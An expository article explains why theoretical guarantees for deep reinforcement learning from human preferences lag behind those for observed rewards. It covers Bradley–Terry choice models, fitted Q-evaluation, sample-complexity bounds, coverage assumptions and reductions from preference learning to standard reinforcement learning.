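# Why guarantees for deep reinforcement learning from human preferences lag behind those for observed rewards

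## What differs between learning from rewards and learning from preferences?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns to make sequences of decisions. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and arrives in a new state. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to collect a high total reward. In the standard observed-reward setting, the agent receives the reward as a number after every action, like points in a video game. In the preference setting, the data contain no reward numbers. Instead, a person picks the better of two behaviours, and the learner must infer the reward from many such choices. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks with many layers to represent the functions the agent learns, works with either kind of data.

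Theory is less developed for learning from preferences than for learning from rewards. Li, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Preference-Based Nonparametric Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Networks*, reported that they knew of no existing guarantee for deep reinforcement learning from human preferences. The studies of deep reinforcement learning that they reviewed all assumed a reward supplied by the environment, and the theoretical studies of preference data did not cover deep networks. Their paper proves a guarantee for one task, estimating how good a given policy is. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) analysed neural networks fitted to comparisons as a form of logistic regression, and Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, bounded the loss from acting on such a network.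 Luo and colleagues still described the errors of deep networks in this setting as "theoretically underexplored", and *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) assumes that the true reward is a linear function of some features.

### States, policies and values

Both settings use the same mathematical model, the finite-horizon Markov decision process. The horizon H is the number of steps in an episode. At step h the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The action earns a reward rₕ(s, a), and the environment draws the next state s′ from a probability distribution that depends only on h, s and a. The sequence of states and actions in one episode is a trajectory. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state at each step, and its value is the expected sum of the H rewards when the agent follows π.

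The Q-function Qₕ(s, a) is the expected total reward from step h to the end of the episode if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. It obeys the Bellman recursion:

Qₕ(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + E[Qₕ₊₁(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the action that π picks in the next state, E is the average over the random outcomes, and Q after the last step is zero. Suppose an action earns 0.3 now and leads, with equal chance, to a state from which π collects a further 0.8 or one from which it collects 0.4. The expected remainder is 0.6, so Q is 0.9. The recursion is useful because it breaks an H-step problem into H one-step problems.

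Ji, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Off-Policy Evaluation on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep Networks*, applied it to off-policy evaluation, which means estimating the value of one policy from data that another policy gathered. A hospital faces this problem when it wants to judge a new treatment rule from the records of an old one. The method, fitted Q-evaluation, runs backwards. For each step there are K records of the form (state, action, next state, reward). Beginning at the last step, the method trains a network to predict the following target from the state and action in each record:

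target = r + average of Q̂ₕ₊₁(s′, a′) over the actions a′ that π would choose in s′

Q̂ₕ₊₁ is the network from the step just completed (the hat marks an estimate). The method then moves back one step and repeats the regression, and the network for step 1 gives the estimated value of π. The r in the target is the number in the record. It may be noisy, because Ji and colleagues let the environment draw it at random, but its mean is the true reward, so the noise averages out as records accumulate.

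Li and colleagues run the same backward regression on records that contain a state, an action and a next state, but no reward. They change the formula only by replacing r with r̂(s, a), the output of a separate network that they have already fitted to comparisons.

Error in the learned reward r̂ behaves differently from noise in a recorded reward. If r̂ overrates an action by 0.2 in some state, it does so in every record of that action in that state, so collecting more transitions doesn't reduce the error. Only more or better comparisons, or a more suitable reward network, can reduce it. These errors can also add up over an episode. If r̂ overrates a policy's actions by 0.2 at each of ten steps, the policy's estimated return will be 2 too high. An analysis of the preference setting therefore has to bound the reward network's error first and then follow it through the recursion.

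### The preference pipeline

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought this way of learning to deep networks. Earlier researchers had learned from human preferences on smaller problems, often with rewards built from hand-coded features. The 2017 system kept two networks, one for the policy and one for the reward, and ran three processes alongside each other:

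1. The policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories, while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the sum of predicted rewards.
2. The system picks pairs of short clips from those trajectories, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person marks one as better, calls them equally good, or says that they cannot be compared, in which case the system discards the pair.
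3. Supervised learning fits the reward network to all the comparisons collected so far.

The simulated robotics tasks each used 700 human comparisons, which took less than an hour at an average of three to five seconds per answer. People gave feedback on under 1% of the agent's interactions with the environment, and the reward network estimated the rewards for the rest. Policy training, comparison collection and reward fitting ran at the same time, so the policy was always training against a reward function that was still changing, and new comparisons came from whatever behaviour the policy currently produced. Theorems about a fixed dataset do not directly apply to this arrangement.

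The case for asking people for comparisons instead of scores is practical. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give in some domains. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also reports that they are generally easier to give than ratings, but that each one conveys relatively little information.

The main use of the method has since moved from games and robots to language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe reward fitting followed by policy optimisation as the standard two-stage framework for aligning large language models with human values. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good responses. Annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model r̂ to the results. Finally a reinforcement learning algorithm,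 commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model to maximise

average of r̂(prompt, response) − τ × (divergence from the fine-tuned model)

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because a policy that drifts too far may exploit weaknesses of the reward model without becoming any better by human standards. One-stage methods such as direct preference optimization skip the explicit reward model altogether.

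Many analyses of language models also simplify the decision process by treating the prompt as the state and the entire response as one action, after which the episode ends. This model is called a contextual bandit, and it is equivalent to setting H to 1. The recursion then has no later step, so the response's Q-value is just its reward. A guarantee for this model can be sound and still leave open how reward errors accumulate over the many steps taken by a robot or by a language model working through a long task.

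### What people compare

Preference data comes in several kinds, and a theorem proved for one does not automatically hold for another. In the simplest kind, a person compares two actions in the same state, such as two answers to one question. Luo and colleagues use this kind. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) also start with it in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, and note that their results extend easily to comparisons across different states.

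Li and colleagues use comparisons of state-action pairs. At each step of the horizon, the person sees two pairs, possibly with different states, and chooses among those two and a fixed reference pair whose reward is set to zero in the analysis. The feedback is still about individual steps, so the reward network for step h has its own data.

Comparisons of whole trajectories are coarser than single-step comparisons. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, two trajectories start from the same state, and the person's choice depends on the sum of the rewards along each. The clips in the 2017 experiments fall between the two, since they last only a second or two and generally begin in different states.

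To turn choices into rewards, an analyst needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If options A and B have rewards R(A) and R(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing A equal the difference between the two rewards. When A's reward is higher by 1, the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. For trajectories, R(A) is the sum of the rewards along A, so a trajectory is chosen about 73% of the time whether it earns 0.1 more than the other at each of ten steps or 1 more at a single step and the same everywhere else. Rewards of 1 and 0 produce the same choice probabilities as rewards of 101 and 100, so comparisons identify at most the differences between rewards.

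Fitting a reward model reverses the calculation. Suppose people see the same pair 100 times and choose A 73 times. The reward difference that makes this record most probable is log(73/27), or about 0.99. This is maximum likelihood estimation. With a neural network, the developer likewise searches for weights that maximise the sum, over all comparisons, of the log-probability that the model assigns to the person's actual choice. In practice few pairs recur, so the network has to generalise from one pair to similar ones.

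Researchers use the Bradley–Terry model for convenience and often adjust it. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people still make some mistakes however large the difference in reward. Luo and colleagues analyze a family of choice models, including an older one by Thurstone that uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic curve. Under Thurstone's model, a reward difference of 1 corresponds to an 84% chance that the person prefers the option with the higher reward. The numbers a reward model produces therefore depend partly on the choice model, whereas a recorded reward has a fixed scale.

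### What counts as a guarantee

A guarantee here is a theorem that bounds an error in terms of the number of samples, under stated assumptions. For evaluation, the error is usually the value error, the gap between a policy's estimated and true value. For learning, it is usually the regret (Zhu and colleagues call it suboptimality), the value of the best policy minus the value of the learned policy. Regret can be zero even when the value error is not. Suppose two responses have true rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, and a reward model assigns them 0.7 and 0.6. Both estimates are wrong, but the model ranks the responses correctly, so a policy that picks the top-ranked response has no regret. Luo and colleagues rely on this point to show that clear-cut human preferences lead to better regret bounds.

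Zhu and colleagues prove a typical guarantee for the preference setting. When the reward is linear in d known features, their learner uses n comparisons to achieve regret of order √(d/n), provided that the data cover the right actions. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. The learner is a cautious variant of maximum likelihood that penalizes actions that rarely appear in the data.

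Such bounds should hold for a finite number of samples, because a guarantee that holds only in the limit of infinite data doesn't show how much data a method needs. Jiang and Xie (2025) illustrate this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* with importance sampling, an off-policy evaluation method that weights each recorded trajectory by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The method gives the right answer with unlimited data, but the number of trajectories its guarantee requires grows like Cᴴ, where C is the largest ratio between the two policies' action probabilities and H is the number of steps in a trajectory. If the old policy chose between two actions by coin flip and the new one always follows a fixed sequence, C is 2, and Cᴴ exceeds one million over 20 steps.

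Coverage, or concentrability, measures how well the data represent what the policy of interest would do. In its basic form, it is the largest ratio between the probability of a state-action pair under that policy and its probability in the data. If there is only one state, the policy always takes the left-hand action and the data contain that action half the time, then the ratio is 2 however long the episode lasts. Methods that estimate Q-functions can use this milder ratio, so they may avoid the factor of one million. In the preference setting, two datasets, the transitions and the comparisons, must both represent the states and actions that the policy visits. Li and colleagues' bound has a separate mismatch term for each dataset.

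The error of a fitted network has three possible sources:

- **Approximation error** remains with unlimited data, because no network in the chosen class matches the target exactly. A model that can only draw straight lines will never fit a reward that peaks at moderate speed and falls off on either side.
- **Estimation error** comes from having finitely many samples. If a person prefers A to B 73% of the time, ten comparisons will split five to five in about 7% of cases, and the fitted reward difference will then be 0 when the truth is 1.
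- **Optimization error** comes from training that stops short of the best network in the class, as when an engineer halts a run after a day although another week would have improved the fit.

Luo and colleagues bound the shortfall of their fitted reward network by the sum of approximation error and estimation error. A larger network can represent more reward functions, which lowers approximation error, but it can also fit more of the chance patterns in a finite sample, which raises estimation error. Deep-network theorems of this kind therefore set the network's width and depth according to the amount of data.

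The bounds of Ji, Li and Luo and their colleagues leave out optimization error because all three papers define the learned network as the exact best fit to the data. Developers have no procedure that is guaranteed to find that network. According to Liu and colleagues, they usually use stochastic gradient training on small batches of comparisons, and the three bounds do not cover how close this training comes to the best fit.

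Many guarantees rule out approximation error by assuming realizability, which means that the function class contains the true function. For example, if the learner considers all linear functions of the given features, the true reward must be one of them. The linear analyses of 2023 and 2026 both make this assumption. According to Li and colleagues, no earlier work on human feedback had dealt with the case where it fails. That case is the natural one for deep networks, since a network of limited size can usually only approximate the true reward.

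Realizability does not guarantee that estimates of a Q-function converge. Jiang and Xie recount a 1996 result of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy about fitted Q-evaluation in problems without a fixed last step, where the method runs its regression repeatedly. The estimates can diverge even with infinite data, exact minimisation and a one-parameter linear class that contains the true Q-function. This can happen because each regression takes its target from the previous one's output, and those intermediate targets may lie outside the class even though the true Q-function lies inside it.

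Bellman completeness rules this out by assuming that one step of the recursion turns any function in the class into another function in the class. The assumption fails, for example, if the class contains only straight lines and the environment's dynamics turn a straight line into a curve. Adding functions to the class does not reliably help, because each new function brings a new target that the class must also contain.

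Ji and colleagues use a looser version suited to deep networks, in which one step of the recursion must produce a function smooth enough for a network to approximate. This condition covers both the reward and the transitions. Li and colleagues have to split it into two assumptions, that the transition part is smooth and that the reward is a smooth function of a small number of underlying features.

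## What has been proved about deep reinforcement learning when rewards are observed?

When the data contain rewards, each update of a Q-function is a regression problem in which the network has to predict a number that the algorithm can compute from the data. Most guarantees for deep reinforcement learning build on the substantial statistical theory of regression with neural networks. The proofs bound the error of one regression and then work out how errors pass from each regression to the next.

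Theorists have analyzed the neural network in two main ways. Some choose its size so that approximation error and estimation error are about equal, and assume that training finds the best fit. Others make the network so wide that it behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, which lets them analyze training too.

### Choosing the size of the network

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning*, studied the deep Q-network algorithm (DQN), which Mnih and co-authors had applied to Atari video games in 2015. DQN searches for the best policy instead of evaluating a given one. It works in the discounted setting, where an episode has no last step and a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ times its face value. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. For each recorded transition the network has to predict

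target = r + γ × (the largest Q̂(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

Much of DQN's stability comes from two techniques. It stores past transitions in a replay memory, which held up to a million in the Atari work, and trains on random batches from it because consecutive transitions are too similar. It also computes the targets with a separate copy of the network, called the target network, which it updates only occasionally.

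Fan and colleagues simplified the algorithm by replacing the replay memory with independent draws from a fixed distribution and keeping each target network unchanged until the regression had reached its best fit. The result is fitted Q-iteration, which draws K transitions, computes their targets from the current network, fits a new network to those targets, and repeats with fresh transitions.

Their analysis also gives a statistical reason for the target network. If the same network appears in the prediction and in the target, the expected squared error includes the variance of the target, which changes with the weights. Training can then reduce the loss by making the targets less variable instead of making the Q-function more accurate. With a frozen target network, the variance doesn't depend on the weights being trained, so training can reduce the expected loss only by bringing the predictions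 closer to the expected targets.

The size of the network follows from a short calculation. Let α be the smoothness of the function to fit (roughly, how many derivatives it has) and d the number of inputs. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a network with W nonzero weights can match such a function to within W^(−α/d), so the squared approximation error is W^(−2α/d). The squared estimation error is about W/K. It depends on the logarithm of the covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate every network in the class to a given accuracy, and this logarithm grows roughly in proportion to W. The two errors are equal when

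W = K^(d/(2α+d)), which gives an error of K^(−α/(2α+d))

For α = 2, d = 10 and a million transitions, the best network has about 19,000 weights. With 128 times as much data, the best network has 32 times as many weights and half the error.

The theorem then turns the error of one regression into a bound on the learned policy. After J rounds, the average gap between the best policy's Q-function and the learned policy's Q-function is at most

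C × φ × (number of actions) × γ/(1−γ)² × K^(−α/(2α+d)) × (logarithms) + 4γ^(J+1) R/(1−γ)²

Here R is the largest possible reward, C is a constant and φ measures coverage. The last term is the error from stopping after finitely many rounds, and it shrinks quickly. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, it falls below 0.01 after 100 rounds. The first term depends on the data, and more rounds do not reduce it.

No method can improve the exponent for α-smooth functions in general, since K^(−α/(2α+d)) is also the best worst-case rate for ordinary regression. The exponent can improve when the target has more structure. For example, it becomes α/(2α+1) if the target is a sum of functions that each take one input. With α = 2 and d = 10, halving the error then takes under six times the data instead of 128 times. The constants are still large, since the factor γ/(1−γ)² is 9,900 at γ = 0.99.

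### Making the network very wide

In *A Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Learning with Neural Network Function Approximation*, Xu and Gu (2019) considered independent data unrealistic and analysed an algorithm closer to practice. It learns from one long trajectory, takes one gradient step per transition, and uses no replay memory or target network. If a step takes the weights outside a small ball around their random starting values, the algorithm moves them back into it.

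The analysis rests on a linear approximation. If θ₀ denotes the starting weights, then for weights θ close to them

f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where ∇f(θ₀) lists how much the output changes with each weight. The approximation improves with width because a wide network has so many weights that small changes in each can add up to a large change in the output. A single weight shows why small changes matter: when w moves from 10 to 10.1, w² rises from 100 to 102.01, and the linear approximation predicts 102. The right-hand side is still a complicated function of the state and action, but it is linear in θ. The problem therefore resembles Q-learning with a fixed list of features, for which finite-time analyses already existed.

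Xu and Gu bound the squared error of the Q-function, averaged over T training steps. Up to logarithms, the bound has three parts:

3/(1−γ)² × (squared error of the best linearised network) + order 1/√T + order m^(−1/6)

where m is the width. Four times as many steps halve the middle term, while the last term needs a network 64 times as wide. More training doesn't reduce the remaining term at all. It is an approximation error, and at γ = 0.99 the theorem multiplies it by 30,000, so the linearised class must contain something very close to the best Q-function before the guarantee becomes useful. The theorem does not bound this error in terms of smoothness or dimension.

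The data come from a fixed policy under which the starting state's influence on the state distribution decays exponentially fast. This policy must also not differ too much from the greedy policies, which take the action with the highest estimated Q-value. That condition is hard to check because the algorithm is still trying to find the greedy policy. Linearisation fixes the features at those of the randomly initialised network, so training only changes how the network combines them. The theorem covers gradient training, which Fan and colleagues' theorem does not, but only when the network does not learn new features.

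### Evaluating a policy from recorded rewards

The 2022 result of Ji and colleagues on fitted Q-evaluation is the nearest counterpart to the existing preference theorem for deep networks. Fitted Q-evaluation runs one regression for each of the H steps, from the last to the first. Their theorem covers convolutional networks whose outputs lie within ±H, and each regression uses a separate set of K records.

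The proof follows the error through these regressions. Let eₕ be the average error of Q̂ at step h over the states and actions that π visits. It has two sources. The network for step h+1 was wrong, so the targets were wrong, and the regression at step h did not fit its own targets perfectly. Hence

eₕ ≤ eₕ₊₁ + (regression error at step h)

If the later network is 0.1 too high everywhere, the targets one step earlier are also 0.1 too high, and the new regression adds its own error, so errors add up rather than multiply. The true reward cancels when the correct and incorrect targets are compared, but this no longer happens when a learned reward replaces it.

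Adding up H regression errors gives the theorem. On average over datasets,

|estimated value − true value| ≤ C × H² × κ × K^(−α/(2α+d)) × (log K)^(5/2)

One factor of H comes from the number of regressions, and the other from the returns they predict, which can be as large as H. The factor κ measures the mismatch between π and the data.

The exponent has the same form as in Fan and colleagues' smooth example, but d is now the intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the data, however many raw inputs D the network receives. An image of a cart balancing a pole may contain 18,000 numbers, but the state can be described with four: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole. Ji and colleagues assume that the possible states and actions form a smooth d-dimensional surface inside the D-dimensional space of inputs. They cover the surface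 with small patches, flatten each patch into a d-dimensional cube, approximate the target there with simple piecewise polynomials, and show that one convolutional network can carry out all these operations. Because the polynomials have only d variables, the network's main size parameter only has to grow as K^(d/(2α+d)).

If α = 2 and d = 10, the exponent is 2/14, or 1/7, so halving the error takes 2⁷ = 128 times as many records, ignoring the logarithm. With d = 4 it takes 16 times as many. An earlier bound by Nguyen-Tang and co-authors (2021) had the exponent α/(2α+2D). For the 18,000-number image, halving that bound would take 2¹⁸⁰⁰² times as much data, so it gives no useful guarantee for learning from images. In the newer bound, D affects only a constant, which grows polynomially with D.

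#### Measuring the mismatch between policies

Each regression is accurate on average over the data, whereas the theorem needs accuracy over the states and actions that π visits. Many analyses pay for this change with the largest ratio between the two distributions. Ji and colleagues use a restricted chi-squared divergence χ², which satisfies

1 + χ² = the largest value of (average of f under π)² / (average of f² under the data)

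where f ranges over sums of a network in the chosen class and a smooth function. The regression errors all belong to this set. The factor κ is the average of √(1 + χ²) over the H steps.

The restriction to such functions matters because two distributions can differ in ways that make no difference to any of them. Suppose the data are spread evenly over ten almost identical camera angles and π always produces the same one. The largest ratio is 10, but if every f takes nearly the same value at all ten angles, the quotient above is close to 1 and the mismatch has almost no effect.

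The ratio can even be infinite while the divergence is modest. For two normal distributions of unit variance whose centres are 1 apart, the ratio grows without limit in one tail, but the ordinary chi-squared divergence, which is never smaller than the restricted one, gives a factor of only 1.65. With the centres 3 apart the factor is 90, so the ordinary divergence no longer guarantees a small factor. The restricted divergence has a greater advantage when the class contains fewer functions, but it would be hard to calculate for a real network.

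#### A test on images

Ji and colleagues tried the method on the cart-and-pole task with H = 100, using images at two resolutions. The policy being evaluated had a true value of about 65.2. The data came from a mixture of 80% this policy and 20% random actions. With 5,000 samples, the estimates were 60.4 ± 2.8 at high resolution and 60.0 ± 3.3 at low resolution. With 20,000 samples, they were 65.0 ± 1.6 and 65.1 ± 2.0.

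Quadrupling the number of pixels made little difference, as the theorem predicts. This is a mild test, though, because it covers only one environment and two resolutions, and the data are close to the policy of interest. The bound is also loose here. With α = 2, d = 4 and K = 20,000, the product H² × K^(−1/4) is about 840 before including the constant, the mismatch and the logarithm, while no return in this task can exceed 100. The theorem is useful for predicting how the error scales with data and dimension, but much less useful for predicting how large the error will be.

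### Dependent data

In practice, transitions come from trajectories, so they are not independent. Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Independence Assumption*, extended Fan and colleagues' analysis to batches of dependent transitions. They measure dependence by how much knowing the past can change the expected value of a slowly varying function of a later observation, and assume that this effect shrinks exponentially as the time gap grows.

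With smoothness α and intrinsic dimension d, their error bound for deep Q-learning shrinks as

K^(−α/(2α+2d)), compared with K^(−α/(2α+d)) for independent data

For α = 2 and d = 10, the exponent drops from 1/7 to 1/12, so halving the bound takes 4,096 times as much data instead of 128 times.

Both rates are upper bounds, so comparing them doesn't establish that dependent data worsen the true rate this much. In the proof, exponentially fading dependence reduces the effective number of samples only from K to about K/log K, which alone would worsen the rate by a logarithmic factor. The larger loss arises because the network's size W enters the estimation error as W²/K, instead of the W/K for independent data. A sharper argument might recover part of that loss.

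The result also depends on how the algorithm draws its batches. Dependence in a batch fades at least as fast as in the trajectory if the sampler keeps transitions in time order and never picks the same one twice. Standard DQN samples with replacement and meets neither condition, so Halgryn and colleagues propose drawing contiguous blocks. In three standard test environments, they found clear dependence between nearby transitions, and it declined approximately exponentially within the batches from their block sampler. On the cart-and-pole task, dependence faded much more slowly in the raw trajectories, which makes the exponential assumption less convincing for them.

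The analysis still assumes that transitions come from a fixed policy, although the policy in a real DQN run changes during training. It also assumes that the scatter of the targets around their mean is independent of the state and action, which would normally be false in an environment where some actions are riskier than others.

### Learning state values instead of Q-values

Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, analysed algorithms whose network estimates only the value V(s) of each state. To choose an action, the agent uses a model of the environment to predict each action's reward and next state, then compares the actions by their predicted reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Navigation systems have used this design.

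Computing the target from the action the agent actually took, including any exploratory action, introduces an error that does not depend on sample size. If a state offers two actions worth 1 and 0, and the agent acts at random 10% of the time and otherwise takes the better action, the average target is 0.95. Unlimited data and perfect training would still give that value, although the best achievable value is 1.

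Kolomeytsev splits the error of each update into six residuals:

- fitting: the network does not match the average of its own targets
- transition reuse: the algorithm trains repeatedly on the same recorded outcomes
- target construction: a stored target may come from an outdated network, or from a predicted next state instead of the observed one
- replay: the stored actions come from a different mixture of policies than the current one
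- action selection: the network has changed since the last target update, or the model scores actions wrongly
- exploration: the agent sometimes acts at random on purpose

The expected loss of the final policy is at most a weighted sum of these residuals. Only the latest H − 1 blocks of updates have nonzero weight, because the state includes a count of remaining steps and an error can pass backwards through at most H − 1 of them. If a run has fewer blocks than that, the bound also includes a term that depends on the starting network.

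The theorem gives no single rate in K for the whole algorithm, because each residual needs its own bound. It does give rates in the horizon H. When γ is close to 1 and one sampling distribution serves all H levels of the countdown, the best multiplier on squared-average errors grows as H^(5/2). If the simulator can draw states separately for each level, and the data cover every level well, the multiplier grows only as H². At H = 100, the second multiplier is about ten times smaller, ignoring constants.

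Convergence to the best policy is proved only for an idealised version of the algorithm. In that version, a simulator resets to states from a chosen distribution, the algorithm uses each outcome once, the regression is nearly exact, and the agent knows the exact expected score of every action. For ordinary replay with stochastic gradient descent, the proof shows only that the policy loss vanishes if all six residuals do. Kolomeytsev also constructs a case in which errors in the action scores keep the loss above zero permanently.

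### Continuous actions

Deep Q-learning compares a finite list of actions, so it does not suit a robot that sets joint torques, which vary continuously. Actor-critic methods train a critic to estimate the Q-function and use it to improve the policy, called the actor. *Neural Actor-Critic Learning with Minimax Critics and Reflected Langevin Sampling* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version where the probability of an action is approximately proportional to exp(Q̂(s, a)/τ), where Q̂ is the critic's estimate. A lower temperature τ makes the policy favour actions with higher Q̂ more strongly. To draw an action, the actor takes many small noisy steps in the direction that increases Q̂, staying inside the allowed range. The critic's slope with respect to the action therefore matters as well as its value, and it can be badly wrong even when the value is accurate.

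The average squared difference between the critic's estimate Q̂(s, a) and the target r + γQ̂(s′, a′) includes the randomness of the next state, a difficulty that DQN addresses with a target network. Huang and colleagues subtract the squared error of a second network trained to predict the same target. When the second network fits the target as well as it can, only the critic's own error remains. The critic minimises the difference between the two squared errors while the second network maximises it, hence "minimax". A penalty on high-order derivatives in the action limits the slopes.

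With K transitions per update, smoothness α above 2 and d state and action coordinates in total, the expected squared errors are, up to logarithms,

value: K^(−2α/(2α+d)), slope: K^(−2(α−1)/(2α+d))

For α = 3 and d = 10, halving the typical value error takes about 40 times as much data, and halving the typical slope error takes 256 times as much.

The guarantee for the policy's return is weaker. If the Q-functions have a single peak in the action and curve downwards strongly enough, the regret bound also depends on the number of action coordinates. In the same example, where two of the ten coordinates belong to the action, halving that bound takes about 1,600 times the data. When the Q-function has several peaks, the method still converges if the temperature falls slowly, but the worst-case number of sampling steps grows faster than any fixed power of K.

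These results assume that every policy has a smooth Q-function. They also assume an unusual way of collecting data. The simulator starts from a uniformly random state and action, follows the current policy for a random number of steps, and then records one transition. At γ = 0.99, recording one transition requires simulating 100 on average. The theorem applies to the exact solution of the minimax problem, but the experiments used a gradient-based approximation.

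### What the theorems take for granted

The conditions on data and training differ enough that a comparison of exponents alone would mislead.

| Work | Source of the transitions | What the data must cover | Training that the theorem covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | independent draws, fresh each round | whatever any sequence of policies could reach | exact best fit |
| Xu and Gu | one trajectory of a fixed policy | actions close to the greedy ones | gradient steps near the starting weights |
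| Ji and colleagues | independent draws, fresh for each step | what the evaluated policy visits | exact best fit |
| Halgryn and colleagues | dependent batches from a fixed policy | whatever the policies met during learning could reach | exact best fit |
| Kolomeytsev, convergence result | simulator resets, each outcome used once | whatever any sequence of policies could reach | nearly exact best fit |
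| Huang and colleagues | simulator resets with the current policy | all states and actions, by design | exact minimax solution |

All the rates that depend on smoothness assume some form of Bellman completeness. Fan and colleagues show that it holds when the rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly, and in some environments with deterministic transitions. It can fail in simple cases, such as a game that awards a point the moment a ball crosses a line. The reward jumps at the line, and one step of the Bellman recursion gives the target a jump too. Without such a condition, off-policy evaluation can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with the horizon, even if the true Q-function is linear in known features, according to a 2021 result by Wang, Foster and Kakade that Ji and colleagues cite.

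The theorems differ most clearly from practice in how the network is trained. The results with good rates in K assume that the algorithm finds the best network in the class. Xu and Gu's result follows gradient steps, but it applies only while the weights stay near their starting point. None of the six shows that ordinary gradient training, with a network that learns new features, reaches the K^(−α/(2α+d)) rate.

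Coverage is a mild assumption for evaluation, where the analyst knows the policy and can check whether the data resemble its behaviour. It is much stronger for learning a policy, because the data must represent policies that the algorithm has not yet found. In a maze that requires 15 correct left-or-right choices in a row, an agent that flips a coin at each junction reaches the exit about once in 33,000 attempts. The coverage constant is still finite, so Fan and colleagues' theorem applies, but it doesn't show how to gather better data. Halgryn and colleagues point to other work that does address exploration, in which Fanghui Liu and co-authors (2022) and Zhang and co-authors (2023) analyse agents that mix greedy actions with random ones. In the six results above, the exploration has either already happened or a simulator makes it unnecessary.

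## Is learning from preferences harder in principle?

A comparison carries less information than two rewards because it shows which is higher but not their values. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, argue that this loss need not make learning much harder. Their method turns comparisons into approximate rewards and passes them to an existing algorithm for the observed-reward setting. This approach is called a reduction, and it lets the existing algorithm's guarantee carry over to learning from preferences.

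Wang and colleagues separately count the episodes that the agent runs in its environment (which they call sample complexity) and the comparisons that people make (query complexity). An engineer can often simulate millions of episodes easily, but every comparison takes someone's time.

### Converting comparisons into rewards

The preference-to-reward interface sits between the standard algorithm and the person. It begins with a class of candidate reward functions and a reference trajectory τ₀, which it gets by running a random policy. The standard algorithm runs its episodes as usual. Each time it requests the reward of a trajectory τ, the interface follows these steps:

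1. If it has labelled τ before, it returns the same label.
2. Otherwise it computes r(τ) − r(τ₀) for every remaining candidate r. If all these values lie within 2ε₀ of each other, where ε₀ is a chosen tolerance, it returns one of them without consulting anyone.
3. If the candidates disagree by more than that, a person compares τ with τ₀ m times, and the interface converts the share of wins into a reward difference.
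4. It stores the new label and discards every candidate whose squared errors on the stored labels add up to more than ε₀²/4.

The labels measure each trajectory's reward relative to that of τ₀. This shifts every reward by the same constant, so it doesn't change which policy is best. The procedure also works when people compare single state-action pairs, which suits algorithms that need a reward at every step. Comparing whole trajectories requires an algorithm that can learn from one number per episode.

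Step 3 relies on m independent answers about the same pair. A person who sees the same two clips a hundred times will probably repeat the first answer. Wang and colleagues raise this doubt themselves about an extension in which one person ranks many copies of two items at once.

### Why small reward errors are tolerable

The interface's labels can be off by up to 2ε₀, so the standard algorithm must tolerate errors of that size. Wang and colleagues call an algorithm g-robust if it still finds a policy whose value is within ε of the best when every reward may be off by up to g. They then set ε₀ to g/2.

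Robustness to reward errors is easy to prove when the environment has a small number of states and actions. Suppose each step's reward is wrong by at most ε/(4H), so the value of any policy over H steps is wrong by at most ε/4. Suppose the algorithm finds a policy within ε/2 of the best according to these wrong rewards. The best policy under the true rewards may be ε/4 better than it appeared, and the chosen policy ε/4 worse, so the chosen policy falls short of the best by at most ε. With H = 10 and ε = 0.4, this bound holds for reward errors of up to 0.01 per step.

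The main theorem assumes that the candidate class contains the true reward. It also assumes that the analyst knows the link function, which converts reward differences into choice probabilities, and that its slope is at least α. With a g-robust algorithm, the combination then finds a policy within ε of the best using

- the same number of episodes as the standard algorithm needs with observed rewards
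- on the order of d²/(α²g²) comparisons, ignoring logarithms

Here d is the eluder dimension of the reward class, which limits how many trajectories can reach step 3. Each trajectory that does needs about d/(α²g²) comparisons, because the squared errors of up to d labels must sum to less than the threshold in step 4. The total number of comparisons is the number of these trajectories multiplied by the comparisons each one needs.

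Learning from preferences may require many human comparisons even when it takes the same number of episodes as learning from observed rewards. For one standard algorithm in an environment with S states and A actions, the theorem gives about H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons. If people compare single steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the Bradley–Terry slope α is at least 0.197. With 50 state-action pairs and H = 10, the formulas give over 100 times as many comparisons as episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

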